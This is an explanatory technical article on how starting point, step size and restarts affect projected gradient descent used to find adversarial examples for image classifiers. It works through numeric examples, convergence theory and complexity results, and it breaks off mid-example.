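# How starting point, step size and iteration count affect projected gradient descent over neural network inputs

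## What projected gradient descent over inputs does

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an iterative method for maximizing or minimizing a function when only some inputs are allowed. Machine learning researchers often run it on a trained neural network, keeping the weights (the numbers adjusted during training) fixed and changing the input, such as the pixel values of an image. Its best-known use is testing image classifiers, where it searches for a change to a photograph that is too small for a person to notice but makes the classifier assign the wrong label. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls it arguably the most widely used gradient-based attack. Researchers also use such searches to visualize what a network responds to and to reconstruct inputs from its internal values.

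Projected gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the best allowed input for a neural network. Its result depends on the starting point, the step size and the number of steps, so two people who test the same network on the same image can get different answers.

### The problem and the update

PGD tries to find the input x with the highest objective value L(x) in the allowed set S, which contains the inputs that the search may return.

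Training also follows gradients, but it holds the data fixed and changes the weights θ to reduce the average loss over many examples. A search over inputs holds θ fixed and changes x, and each image is a separate problem. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) omits θ from its formulas because it is fixed. Backpropagation computes both kinds of gradient. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) combines the two problems by placing a maximisation over inputs inside the minimisation over weights, which is the idea behind adversarial training.

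In robustness tests, S usually contains the images in which every pixel lies within ε of its original value and within the valid pixel range. This set is a box, which the literature calls an ℓ∞ ball. For CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual ε is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between zero and full brightness. The main alternative is a Euclidean ball, which limits the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, so a large change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the others. Neither set exactly captures what people see as similar, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that no distance measure does. Some searches need no original image. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) start from random noise, let every pixel take any valid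 value, and climb until the network gives a chosen class more than 90% probability.

PGD repeats one update:

x(t+1) = P(x(t) + α g(t))

Here x(t) is the iterate, meaning the input after t steps, and x(0) is the starting point. The vector g(t) is the direction of the step. In the simplest version, it is the gradient of L with respect to the input at x(t), which gives, for each pixel, how fast L rises as that pixel gets brighter. The step size α sets how far the update moves. The projection P maps a point to the nearest allowed input, so a point that is already allowed stays the same. To minimise L, the plus sign becomes a minus.

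Strictly, a method that increases the loss performs gradient ascent, and Cevher (2024), in *Mathematics of Data*, calls the usual name, "projected gradient descent", incorrect. Mądry and colleagues justify the name by treating the method as descent on the negative of the loss.

### Projection

Projecting onto a box means clipping. Any pixel above its upper limit or below its lower limit is set to that limit, and the rest are unchanged. For example, if a two-pixel image has original values (0.50, 0.20) and ε = 0.10, the first pixel may range from 0.40 to 0.60 and the second from 0.10 to 0.30. If the current iterate is (0.58, 0.22) and the step adds 0.04 to the first pixel and subtracts 0.04 from the second, the result is (0.62, 0.18). Only the first pixel is out of range, so clipping gives (0.60, 0.18).

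Projection onto a Euclidean ball rescales the displacement from the original when it is longer than the radius. With the same original and a radius of 0.10, a step of (0.06, 0.12) from the iterate (0.56, 0.24) leads to (0.62, 0.36). The displacement from the original is then (0.12, 0.16), which has length 0.20, twice the radius. Projection halves it to (0.06, 0.08) and returns (0.56, 0.28). The first pixel is back where it was before the step, because rescaling shrinks every coordinate of the displacement, including small ones. If the result falls outside the valid pixel range, implementations commonly clip it. The clipped point is still inside the ball, but it may not be the allowed point nearest to where the step led.

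### The sign step

For the box constraint, most implementations keep only the sign of each gradient coordinate, so g(t) consists of +1s and −1s and every pixel moves by exactly α before clipping.

In a linear approximation near x, a small change δ alters the objective by about g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …, where gᵢ is the gradient at pixel i. In a box, each δᵢ can range from −ε to ε independently of the others. The sum is therefore largest when every pixel changes by the full ε in the direction of its own gradient, δᵢ = ε sign(gᵢ), and the gain is ε times the sum of the |gᵢ|. Zhao (2026) proves this in *From Approximation to Emergence* as one case of a general result about norms. In the Euclidean ball, where ε limits the length of δ as a whole, the same result shows that the best δ points along the gradient and has length ε. The gain in the box can be large even when ε is tiny. Goodfellow, Shlens and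 Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that for a linear model it grows in proportion to the number of pixels, since many imperceptible changes all push the output the same way.

If the gradient is (2.0, −0.1), a raw gradient step moves the first pixel twenty times as far as the second, while a sign step moves both the same distance. The box limits each pixel separately, so moving the second pixel less does not let the first move further.

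In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared sign steps with raw gradient steps on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with ε = 8/255. After seven steps, 86.9% of pixels were at the edge of their allowed range with sign steps, compared with 59.1% with raw gradient steps. The network still classified 43.19% of the test images correctly under the sign version and 44.54% under the raw version, so the sign version was the stronger attack by 1.35 percentage points. They tuned the step size separately for each version and gave each the start that suited it, a random one for the sign version and the unchanged image for the raw version.

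Their next result complicates the explanation. They let the running total of raw gradient steps go outside the box and clipped only the copy fed to the network. Accuracy fell further, to 42.88%, with just 70.6% of pixels at the edge. Raw gradients are therefore weaker partly because clipping at every step discards information about size. On a few of their other networks, the ordinary raw version already did slightly better than the sign version. The sign step is a sensible default for the box, but the linear argument does not show that it is the best choice over a whole run.

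### The losses

A tester wants to know whether the network misclassifies x, but the yes-or-no answer stays constant under almost every small change to x, so it has no useful gradient. PGD therefore needs a surrogate loss, a differentiable function that tends to be high when the network misclassifies x.

A classifier produces one score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials: p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k). The cross-entropy loss for an image whose true class is y is −log p_y. It is near zero when the network gives the true class a probability near 1, and it rises as that probability falls.

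The margin loss is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the true class. It is positive exactly when some wrong class has a higher logit than the true one. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* compared seven objectives for altering an image so that the network classifies it as a chosen wrong class, and found one of this form the most effective.

Cross-entropy and margin loss can rank the same inputs differently. Suppose a network has three classes, the first class is correct, and one input gives logits (1.0, 0.9, 0.9). The true class has probability 0.36, the cross-entropy is 1.03 and the margin loss is −0.1, so the network classifies the input correctly. A second input gives logits (1.0, 1.1, −5.0). The true class has probability 0.47, the cross-entropy is 0.75 and the margin loss is +0.1, so the network misclassifies it. A search that maximizes cross-entropy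 would rank the first input higher and miss the error.

An adversarial example is an input in the allowed set that the network misclassifies although it classifies the original correctly. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that when the surrogate loss is only an upper bound on the classification error, even its exact maximum over that set may not be an adversarial example, and better optimisation alone cannot fix this.

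### From one step to many

PGD grew out of the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which starts at the original image and takes a single sign step of size ε. For a linear classifier such as logistic regression, this step reaches the most damaging point in the box. In their test on handwritten 3s and 7s, it raised a logistic regression model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. In a deep network, the gradient changes on the way to the edge of the box. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found networks less linear in the direction of the fast gradient sign step than in random directions. The basic iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues takes smaller steps, recomputing the gradient and clipping after each one. They moved each pixel by one brightness level at a time, for ten steps when ε was eight levels. Mądry and colleagues kept this update but started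 each run at a random point in the box and restarted it many times. In the cleverhans software library, PGD adds one setting to the basic iterative method, a switch for the initial random perturbation, according to *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018).

Durgule (2026) gives an example of a fully described search in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, which tested small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale images of clothing. He maximised cross-entropy over a box with ε = 0.1 or 0.2 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, using 20 sign steps of size 0.25ε. To measure robustness, he ran three random starts per image and kept the most damaging result.

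### What can differ between two runs

Two runs on the same network and image may return different inputs, reach different objective values, or lead to different conclusions about whether an adversarial example exists among the allowed inputs. These differences do not have to occur together.

Mądry and colleagues found that runs from different random starts ended at points about as far apart as random points in the box, but with closely clustered losses. Even a small difference in loss can determine whether the returned input is adversarial. For example, an input with a margin loss of +0.01 is adversarial, while one with −0.01 is not. A larger difference may have no such effect, as when two runs reach cross-entropies of 3 and 6 and the network is wrong at both end points.

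Durgule recorded the loss and the predicted label separately after every step. Among his adversarially trained networks, average loss curves looked much alike even where robust accuracy differed substantially. The networks differed more clearly in the number of steps before the label first changed. A loss curve is therefore a poor substitute for checking whether the label changed. Which of the three differences matters depends on the purpose. A robustness test reports whether the label changed, whereas someone trying to recover an unknown input needs the input itself.

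### Robust accuracy and failed searches

Measured robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the search found no adversarial example. If a network classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and PGD finds adversarial examples for 400 of those, its measured robust accuracy is 50%. If a second run from other starting points succeeds on 30 of the remaining 500, the figure drops to 47%. When testers count an image as a failure if any run finds an adversarial example, more searching can lower the figure but never raise it.

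The goal is to measure the share of images for which no adversarial example exists. Salvatore and colleagues note that accuracy under attack is an upper bound on this share, because a stronger attack may succeed where the present ones fail. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the sign version left accuracy at 65.51% after one step and 43.19% after seven. The network and ε were the same, so the 22-point difference came entirely from the search. High accuracy under attack is therefore not enough to show that a network is strong, because the search may have been weak. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) introduces the term "obscurity" for the gap between a model's true adversarial risk and the risk measured with a particular attack.

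Finding an adversarial example proves that the network can be fooled on that image, and anyone can verify this by checking the network's label, but a failed run shows only that the points it tried were not adversarial. Testing more images does not remove this limit. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which deals with paraphrases of text, gives a bound for a search that fails in all of n independent trials. With n = 1,000, one can be 95% confident that the same search would succeed on at most about 0.3% of further inputs, though a better search might succeed more often.

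Ruling out misclassified inputs requires a certificate rather than an attack. Zhao describes a certificate as a mathematical proof that the true class keeps the highest logit everywhere in the allowed set, including at inputs no search has tried. Exact proofs are computationally hard for common networks, so practical methods reason about a larger, simpler set that contains every output the network could produce from the allowed inputs. If that larger set includes a wrong answer, the proof fails, even though the network may never give that answer. The true robust accuracy therefore lies between the share of images with a certificate and the share still classified correctly after the attack.

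## Why non-convexity makes the result depend on the settings

A search over inputs can miss the best one because the objective has more than one peak. If L is concave, curving downward everywhere like a single hill, every peak in the allowed set has the same height. PGD with small enough steps then reaches the maximum value from any start, and the settings only change how long this takes. But L is rarely concave in a neural network's inputs, and PGD uses only the slope at the current iterate, which carries no information about higher peaks elsewhere. The literature calls these problems non-convex because the term comes from minimisation, where a convex objective is the easy case.

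### An example with two peaks

One variable is enough to show all three effects. Take

L(x) = −(x² − 1)² + 0.3x, with x between −2 and 2.

The gradient, −4x³ + 4x + 0.3, is zero at three points. L has a peak of 0.305 near x = 1.036, a lower peak of −0.294 near x = −0.960, and a minimum of −1.011 between them near x = −0.075. In a robustness test, L could be a margin loss, where a positive value means the input is misclassified. The higher peak would then be an adversarial example and the lower one would not.

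At 0.5, for instance, the gradient is 1.8, so a step size of 0.05 moves the iterate to 0.59. The table shows five runs with plain gradient steps, none of which needs clipping.

| Step | Start 0.5, α = 0.05 | Start −0.5, α = 0.05 | Start 1.8, α = 0.05 | Start 1.8, α = 0.15 | Start 0, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | −0.500 | 1.800 | 1.800 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.590 | −0.560 | 1.009 | −0.574 | 0.015 |
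| 2 | 0.682 | −0.622 | 1.020 | −0.760 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 0.770 | −0.683 | 1.027 | −0.908 | 0.055 |
| 5 | 0.910 | −0.793 | 1.033 | −0.960 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 1.026 | −0.932 | 1.035 | −0.960 | 0.376 |
| 20 | 1.036 | −0.960 | 1.036 | −0.960 | 1.014 |
| L at step 20 | 0.305 | −0.294 | 0.305 | −0.294 | 0.303 |

The runs from 0.5 and −0.5 differ only in their starting points, but they end at different peaks and give different verdicts. More steps would not change the result of the run from −0.5, because it has already converged.

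When the run starts at 1.8, the step size decides the outcome. The slope there is about −15.8, so a step size of 0.05 moves the iterate by −0.79, which puts it close to the higher peak. A step size of 0.15 moves it by −2.37, over the higher peak and across the valley. The objective still rises at every step of this second run, first from −4.48 to −0.62, so a plot of the loss would not show that the run had overshot the higher peak.

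The run from 0 moves slowly toward the higher peak because it starts near the valley bottom, where the slope is small. After five steps, it has reached only 0.111. L first becomes positive at step 15, so a tester who stopped after 14 steps would record a failed search, even though one more step would have found an adversarial example. Up to step 12, the run also scores below the lower peak, so someone comparing objective values at that point would prefer the run that is stuck there.

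A peak's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the method, with given settings, ends at that peak. With a step size of 0.05, the two basins meet at the valley bottom. Starts above −0.075 lead to the higher peak, and starts below it lead to the lower one. With a step size of 0.15, each basin splits into separate intervals. Starts between about 1.67 and 2 lead to the lower peak, and starts between −2 and about −1.59 lead to the higher one. A start drawn uniformly from the allowed range has a 52% chance of reaching the higher peak with the smaller step size and a 54% chance with the larger one. Although this probability barely changes, 18% of starts lead to a different peak.

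### Where the search can stop

An unconstrained search can settle only where the gradient is zero. With an allowed set, it can also settle against the boundary. Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Escaping Saddle Points in Constrained Optimization*, give the conditions for minimisation, and reversing the signs gives them for maximisation. A point x̄ is first-order stationary if

∇L(x̄)·(x − x̄) ≤ 0 for every allowed x.

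At a stationary point, no move that stays in the set improves the objective to first order. For a box, this means that a pixel strictly between its limits must have a zero gradient, while a pixel at its upper limit may have a positive one and a pixel at its lower limit may have a negative one. If the example allowed only values from 0 to 0.8, then 0.8 would be stationary even though the slope there is 1.45, because clipping would undo every step to the right. PGD with plain gradient steps stays in place at exactly the stationary points, whatever the step size.

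Second-order stationarity adds a condition on curvature. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of L at x̄. Every displacement d that stays in the set and has ∇L(x̄)·d = 0 must satisfy dᵀHd ≤ 0, so the objective does not curve upward in directions where its slope is zero. Every local maximum satisfies both the first-order and second-order conditions. A strict saddle satisfies only the first-order condition, so the objective can still increase from that point, but this cannot be detected from the slope there.

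In the example, the second derivative is −8.9 at the higher peak, −7.1 at the lower peak and +3.9 at the valley bottom. The valley bottom therefore counts as a strict saddle under this definition, although it is an ordinary minimum of L. A run that starts exactly there never moves, and one that starts nearby escapes slowly. With a step size of 0.05, its distance from the valley bottom grows by about 20% per step, so starting ten times closer adds about 13 steps to the escape. The lower peak meets both conditions. Neither condition compares a point with distant ones, so even a perfect second-order method could return the lower peak.

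The curvature test must be restricted to allowed displacements. To show why, *HOUDINI* (Avdiukhin and Yaroslavtsev, 2023) uses an objective that, turned into a maximisation, is half the squared length of x. This function curves upward in every direction at every point, so no point passes the unconstrained test. On a box, however, it still has local maxima, at corners.

### What convergence theorems guarantee

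Convergence theorems for PGD concern approximately stationary points and do not determine which one a run finds. The tolerance is written τ because ε already stands for the size of the box. A point is τ-stationary if, judging by the local slope, no allowed move of length at most 1 would improve the objective by more than τ. Away from the boundary, this means roughly that the gradient has length at most τ. On a smooth objective with a suitable step size, PGD finds such a point within a number of steps proportional to 1/τ², so making τ ten times smaller makes the bound a hundred times larger.

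Suppose the gradient changes by at most M per unit of distance. A step of size 1/M from a point with gradient length g then raises the objective by at least g²/(2M), provided the step stays inside the allowed set. As long as g exceeds τ, each such step gains at least τ²/(2M). Because the objective cannot exceed its maximum, the number of these steps is at most 2M/τ² times the total possible rise. Mokhtari and colleagues use the same kind of argument with projection included. They assume that the allowed set is convex and bounded and that the gradient changes at a bounded rate. For escaping saddles, they also assume that the second derivatives change at a bounded rate.

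In the two-peak example, M is 44 because the curvature is strongest at the ends of the range. A run from 0 can rise by 1.305. For τ = 0.01, the bound is more than a million steps, but a run with step size 1/44 needs roughly sixty. Such bounds are therefore of little use for choosing the number of steps.

The step-size bound is also conservative. The argument covers step sizes below 2/M, or about 0.045 here, but the runs with 0.05 and 0.15 also converged. Near a peak, the limit depends on the curvature there, and for the higher peak it is about 0.226. With a step size of 0.25, a run from 0.5 ends up alternating between about 0.83 and 1.16. The lower peak is flatter, so a run near it would still converge at that setting, which means the choice of step size can rule out the better of two peaks.

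### ReLU networks and sign steps

Many classifiers violate the smoothness assumption because they use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(u) = max(0, u), whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at u = 0. A network built from these units and linear layers divides the input space into regions, and every logit is a linear function of the input within each region. The gradient can jump at the borders between regions, and where it does, no finite M bounds its rate of change.

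Both cross-entropy and the margin loss are convex functions of the logits, so within one region, where the network is linear, they are convex functions of the input. A convex function cannot have a peak in the interior of a region unless it is flat there. The peaks therefore lie on the borders between regions, where the gradient jumps, or at the edge of the allowed set. The gradient need not shrink as the search approaches a peak on a border, so a test for a small gradient may never succeed. For example, −|x| has a slope of +1 to the left of its peak and −1 to the right. Starting from 0.02, gradient ascent with a step size of 0.05 moves to −0.03, then back to 0.02, and repeats these two steps indefinitely.

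Fixed sign steps cause the same problem even when the objective is smooth, because every pixel moves by α however small the gradient is. In the two-peak example, sign steps of 0.15 from 0.5 reach 0.95 after three steps and then alternate between 0.95 and 1.10. They never get closer to the peak at 1.036, and the gradient's magnitude is above 0.6 at both points.

Even without convexity, sign steps are guaranteed to make some progress if the objective is smooth, meaning that its gradient is Lipschitz with constant M. A sign step of size α on n pixels has squared length α²n, so before clipping it raises the objective by at least α times the sum of the absolute gradients, minus Mα²n/2. This bound is positive only while the average absolute gradient per pixel exceeds Mα/2. Below that threshold, a step may lower the objective. Shrinking α during the run lowers the threshold, which is one reason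 for adaptive step sizes.

PGD often finds adversarial examples for ReLU networks within a few steps, but the theorems do not explain that success, and a tester cannot cite them as evidence that a run has converged.

### A constraint that traps the search at a saddle

Without constraints, gradient descent with a random start and a small enough constant step size avoids strict saddles with probability one, because the starts that lead to them form a set of zero volume. With small steps, it avoids the valley bottom in the two-peak example for the same reason. *Convergence to Second-Order Stationarity for Constrained Non-Convex Optimization* (Nouiehed, Lee and Razaviyayn, 2018) proves that this guarantee can fail with a single linear constraint.

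Their problem is to minimise

f(x, y) = −xy·exp(−x² − y²) + y²/2, subject to x + y ≤ 0.

At the origin, f and its gradient are both zero. The direction (−1, −1) points into the allowed set, and f curves downward along it, so the origin is a strict saddle. The allowed set contains points with lower values, such as those near (−0.71, −0.31), where f is about −0.073.

One run starts at (0.5, −0.5), on the boundary line x + y = 0, with a step size of 0.5. The gradient there is (0.152, −0.652), and subtracting half of it gives (0.424, −0.174). These coordinates sum to 0.25, which breaks the constraint, so projection subtracts 0.125 from each and returns the point to the line at (0.299, −0.299). Further updates give (0.122, −0.122), (0.034, −0.034) and (0.009, −0.009), and the run converges to the origin.

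From every point on this half of the line, the raw step leaves the allowed set, and projection returns the iterate to the line. Along the line, f equals x²·exp(−2x²) + x²/2, which is smallest at the origin. To escape, the iterate would have to move perpendicular to the line, but the slope never points that way during the run.

The same thing happens from nearby starts. From (0.49, −0.51), which lies strictly inside the set, a single update with step size 0.5 reaches the line at about (0.297, −0.297). Nouiehed and colleagues proved that for every constant step size below 2/3, all starts in a small square with a corner at (0.5, −0.5) lead to the origin. The square has positive area, so a random start falls in it with positive probability. Without the constraint, the run from (0.5, −0.5) crosses the line at its first step and goes on to a minimum near (0.71, 0.31).

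The same trap can occur at the edge of a box, such as the one formed by the limits on pixel values. Rotating the plane by 45 degrees turns the slanted line into an upper limit on one coordinate, and plain gradient steps with Euclidean projection behave identically after a rotation. Sign steps depend on the choice of axes, so the proof does not apply to them.

Nouiehed and colleagues conjecture that adding noise to PGD does not solve the problem. Avdiukhin and Yaroslavtsev found a partial remedy, an algorithm that tries each subset of the constraints as the set that holds with equality. Its running time grows as 2 to the power of the number of constraints, so it is practical in theory when that number is about the logarithm of the number of variables. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, that would be about 12 constraints, but a box imposes 6,144, a lower and an upper limit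 on each value.

### How hard the search is in the worst case

A better algorithm might avoid this dependence on the settings. Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve the hardest cases of a problem grows with the length of their description. Its results for this search depend on how good a solution the search must find.

The least demanding goal is to find a first-order stationary point. On a bounded allowed set, one always exists, and checking a candidate is quick. Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues (2020) proved in *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* that finding one is complete for the class CLS (continuous local search), even when the allowed set is the unit square. A complete problem belongs to the class and is as hard as any other problem in it.

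They also proved that CLS consists of exactly the problems that lie in both of two older classes, PLS (polynomial local search) and PPAD. In PLS, there is an enormous list of options, each with a score, and a rule that proposes a neighbour for any option. The task is to find an option whose proposed neighbour is no better. Following the rule always works eventually, but it may take exponentially many steps. In PPAD, there is an enormous collection of one-way paths, and the task is to find another end of a path, given the start of one. Nobody knows a fast method for every problem in either class, and the hardness of CLS also follows from an assumption in cryptography.

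This result matters less for robustness tests than it may appear to, because the obstacle arises when someone wants many correct digits. The problem's description includes the tolerance τ, and writing down τ = 10⁻ᵏ takes only about k digits. The guarantee of order 1/τ² steps then becomes order 10²ᵏ steps, which is exponential in k. With a moderate tolerance, PGD solves the smooth version of the problem in polynomial time, as Fearnley and colleagues point out.

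Second-order points are harder to find, and how hard depends on the definition. *The Computational Complexity of Avoiding Strict Saddle Points in Constrained Optimization* (Kontogiannis, Panageas and Pollatos, 2026) studies two versions. The weaker version checks curvature only along directions in which every limit that holds with equality continues to do so. Finding such a point is PLS-complete with two or more variables, though a known algorithm needs a number of steps polynomial in 1/τ. The full version checks all allowed directions, as in the definition above. Finding a point that passes it is PLS-complete for any fixed number of variables, if there are two or more.

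The two-variable trap shows the difference between the two versions. Along the boundary line, f bends upward at the origin, as it would at a minimum, so the origin passes the weaker test. An algorithm that guarantees only the weaker kind of point could therefore return the same saddle where PGD gets stuck.

Even checking the full condition is hard when the number of variables can grow. Nouiehed and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can check it in time polynomial in the number of variables and in 1/τ. Unlike the obstacle for first-order points, this one does not depend on extreme precision.

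Kontogiannis and colleagues also showed that some of the difficulty remains away from the boundary. Their PLS-hardness result holds on the unit square even when every approximate first-order point lies at least 1/12 from the edge. So unless PLS and CLS are the same class, no efficient update rule that depends continuously on the current point can guarantee finding second-order points. They illustrate the difficulty with (x² − 1)², the two-peak example turned upside down and without the tilt. A continuous rule that moves left from points just left of the middle and right from points just right of it must leave the middle point where it is.

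The most ambitious goal is the exact maximum, which a search needs if it is to prove that no adversarial example exists. For ReLU networks, this is NP-hard, and a short construction shows why. The starting point is 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for n variables so that all of m clauses hold, where each clause requires at least one of three conditions such as "x₁ is true" or "x₄ is false". Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 meaning true. For each clause, let s be the sum of its three conditions, counting xᵢ for "true" and 1 − xᵢ for "false". The network's output is

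- the sum over all clauses of 1 − ReLU(1 − s),
- minus the sum over all inputs of ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1).

A clause contributes 1 if s is at least 1, and less otherwise. The subtracted term for each input is its distance from the nearer of 0 and 1. The output therefore never exceeds m, and it equals m only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause holds. Finding the exact maximum over the box would thus determine whether the formula has a solution. This construction needs only one hidden layer. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time way of choosing PGD's starting points, step sizes and number of steps can find the exact maximum for every ReLU network.

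Claims about how much time an exact search needs have often relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables. Combined with the construction above, it would have implied that exact search takes exponential time in the number of inputs. An OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, so these lower bounds are no longer supported. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, examined the statement verified in the proof checker Lean and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a weaker time bound that is still less than exponential. NP-hardness does not depend on the hypothesis, so it still holds. The refutation also did not provide a faster way to search networks, because the construction turns formulas into networks, not networks into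 formulas. The new algorithm has no practical effect even for formulas, since Szeider calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

### What this leaves open about trained networks

Worst-case results describe the hardest functions anyone can build. Fearnley et al. and Kontogiannis et al. built theirs cell by cell on an exponentially fine grid, so that finding the required kind of stationary point would solve a computationally hard problem. The weights in the ReLU construction are likewise set by hand to encode a formula. Training on photographs is not designed to produce such functions, and the theorems do not show how often a trained network comes close to one.

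A robustness test also does not need to find the exact maximum. Any allowed input with a positive margin loss shows that the network is not robust, even if the loss is higher elsewhere. If adversarial examples fill a large part of the allowed set, projected gradient descent will find one from most starting points. Images are difficult to test when their adversarial examples occupy a small region with a small basin of attraction, and changing the settings is most likely to change the result on these images.

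Such cases could be common when there are many inputs. The sum of n copies of the two-peak function, one for each coordinate, has 2ⁿ peaks. With a step size of 0.05, a random start reaches the highest peak with probability 0.52ⁿ, or about 0.14% for ten coordinates. This sum is easy to maximise one coordinate at a time, but a network is not, because it mixes its inputs. However, Mądry and colleagues found that the losses from random starts clustered together, which suggests that their networks have many peaks of nearly equal height. If so, the choice of peak matters less for the loss. All of the runs could still have missed a rare higher peak. Researchers can check for such peaks directly on networks small enough for exact verifiers.

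## How the starting point changes the result

In the two-peak example, the starting point alone determined whether the search found an adversarial example. Testers of real networks start from the original image, a random point in the allowed set, or a point selected through an earlier computation.

### Where a run can begin

A run from the original image is reproducible, because nothing in the basic method is random after the start. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) starts its runs there when it compares losses, so that differences between random starts don't affect the comparison. The drawback is that repeating the run gives no new result. The gradient at the original image can also be useless. For example, if the objective is the squared distance between the current logits and the original ones, it is at its minimum at the original image, so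 the gradient is zero and PGD never moves.

According to *Batch-in-Batch* (2024), Tramèr and colleagues first proposed random starts to reduce the risk that a complicated loss surface would mislead an attack. Their single-step method began by moving every pixel by the same amount, up or down at random, so it could not start from most points in the box. Wong and colleagues later used a uniform draw, in which each pixel's change is equally likely to take any value from −ε to ε. Mądry and colleagues had already used uniform starts for PGD.

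On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, a uniform random start typically lies at a Euclidean distance of about 1.0 from the original image, and two such starts lie about 1.4 apart. The corners of the box are 1.7 from the original, so random starts are well spread out in pixel space. However, a pixel that starts near the wrong limit has to move almost 2ε to reach the other one, instead of the ε it would move from its original value.

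### The arithmetic of restarts

Let p be the probability that one run from a random start finds an adversarial example for a given image, with all other settings fixed. The run fails with probability 1 − p, and r independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^r. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^r.

| Runs | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 0.1% |
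| 2 | 75% | 19% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 41% | 0.5% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 88% | 2.0% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

If each independent run from a random starting point succeeds with probability p, a 95% chance of at least one success requires at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) runs, which is close to 3/p when p is small. That means five runs for p = 0.5 and 2,995 for p = 0.001. By the same calculation, a tester who sees 20 runs fail cannot rule out a p as high as 14% at the 95% level.

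A search can look finished when it is not, because a test set mixes images with different values of p, the chance that one run from a random start finds an adversarial example. Suppose a network classifies 100 images correctly. For 40 of them p is 0.5, for 10 it is 0.001, and the other 50 have no adversarial examples. On average, measured robust accuracy is 80% after one run, 61.2% after five, 59.9% after ten and 59.8% after twenty. It would still be 59.0% after 100 runs, although the true robust accuracy is 50%.

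A tester might use the runs so far to estimate whether more would help. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next draw produces something new is the share of draws so far whose outcome has occurred exactly once. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) adapts this estimate to a clustering algorithm, where it helps to bound the chance that another restart finds a new and better solution. Simply counting end points would not work for PGD on an image network. If every run ends at a different input, each end point has occurred once and the estimate stays at 100%, however similar the losses are.

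Testers often use only a few restarts. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) attacked the observations of software agents that navigate a grid. Going from one random start to five lowered the agents' measured success rate by 3 to 8 percentage points. The paper's best policy still beat the unprotected one by 10 and 33 points at the two attack strengths, so the conclusion did not change. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares two designs of a network component. Using three random starts per image made attacks succeed more often but did not change the outcome of the comparison.

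A few restarts may not be enough to measure a network's absolute accuracy under attack. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), an attack with 100 steps and no restarts lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluator who added 1,000 random restarts lowered it to 52.9%. He used a subset of 1,000 test images, which has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

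### One hundred thousand starts per image

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues tested how much the random start matters. They used five test images from CIFAR-10 and five from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For each image, they ran PGD on the cross-entropy loss from 100,000 uniform random starts, continuing each run until the loss levelled off. They did this for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. For each image and network, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers.

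The end points, by contrast, lay far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees to one another. Along the straight line between two of them, the loss was highest at the ends and lower in the middle, but even there it was considerably higher than at a random point in the box.

From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no method using only gradients of the loss with respect to the input would find much higher peaks than PGD. They acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist, but argued that such first-order methods would have trouble finding them.

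If none of 100,000 uniform random starts leads to an unusually high loss, then with 95% confidence, starts that would do so fill at most about 0.003% of the box around that image. This is strong evidence about uniform random starts, but it covers only ten images, and losses vary much more for some networks trained with a defence called logit pairing. It is weaker evidence about first-order methods in general, because they can start at points that a uniform draw almost never produces or maximize a different function.

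### When every random start leads toward the same class

Gowal and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, showed that random restarts can miss the best point even when the classifier is linear. Their smallest case has one input value and three classes, and two restarts succeed 75% of the time. The following numbers reproduce it. Let x range from −1 to 1, let the true class have a logit of 0, and let the two wrong classes have logits

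x − 0.9 and −0.8x − 0.9.

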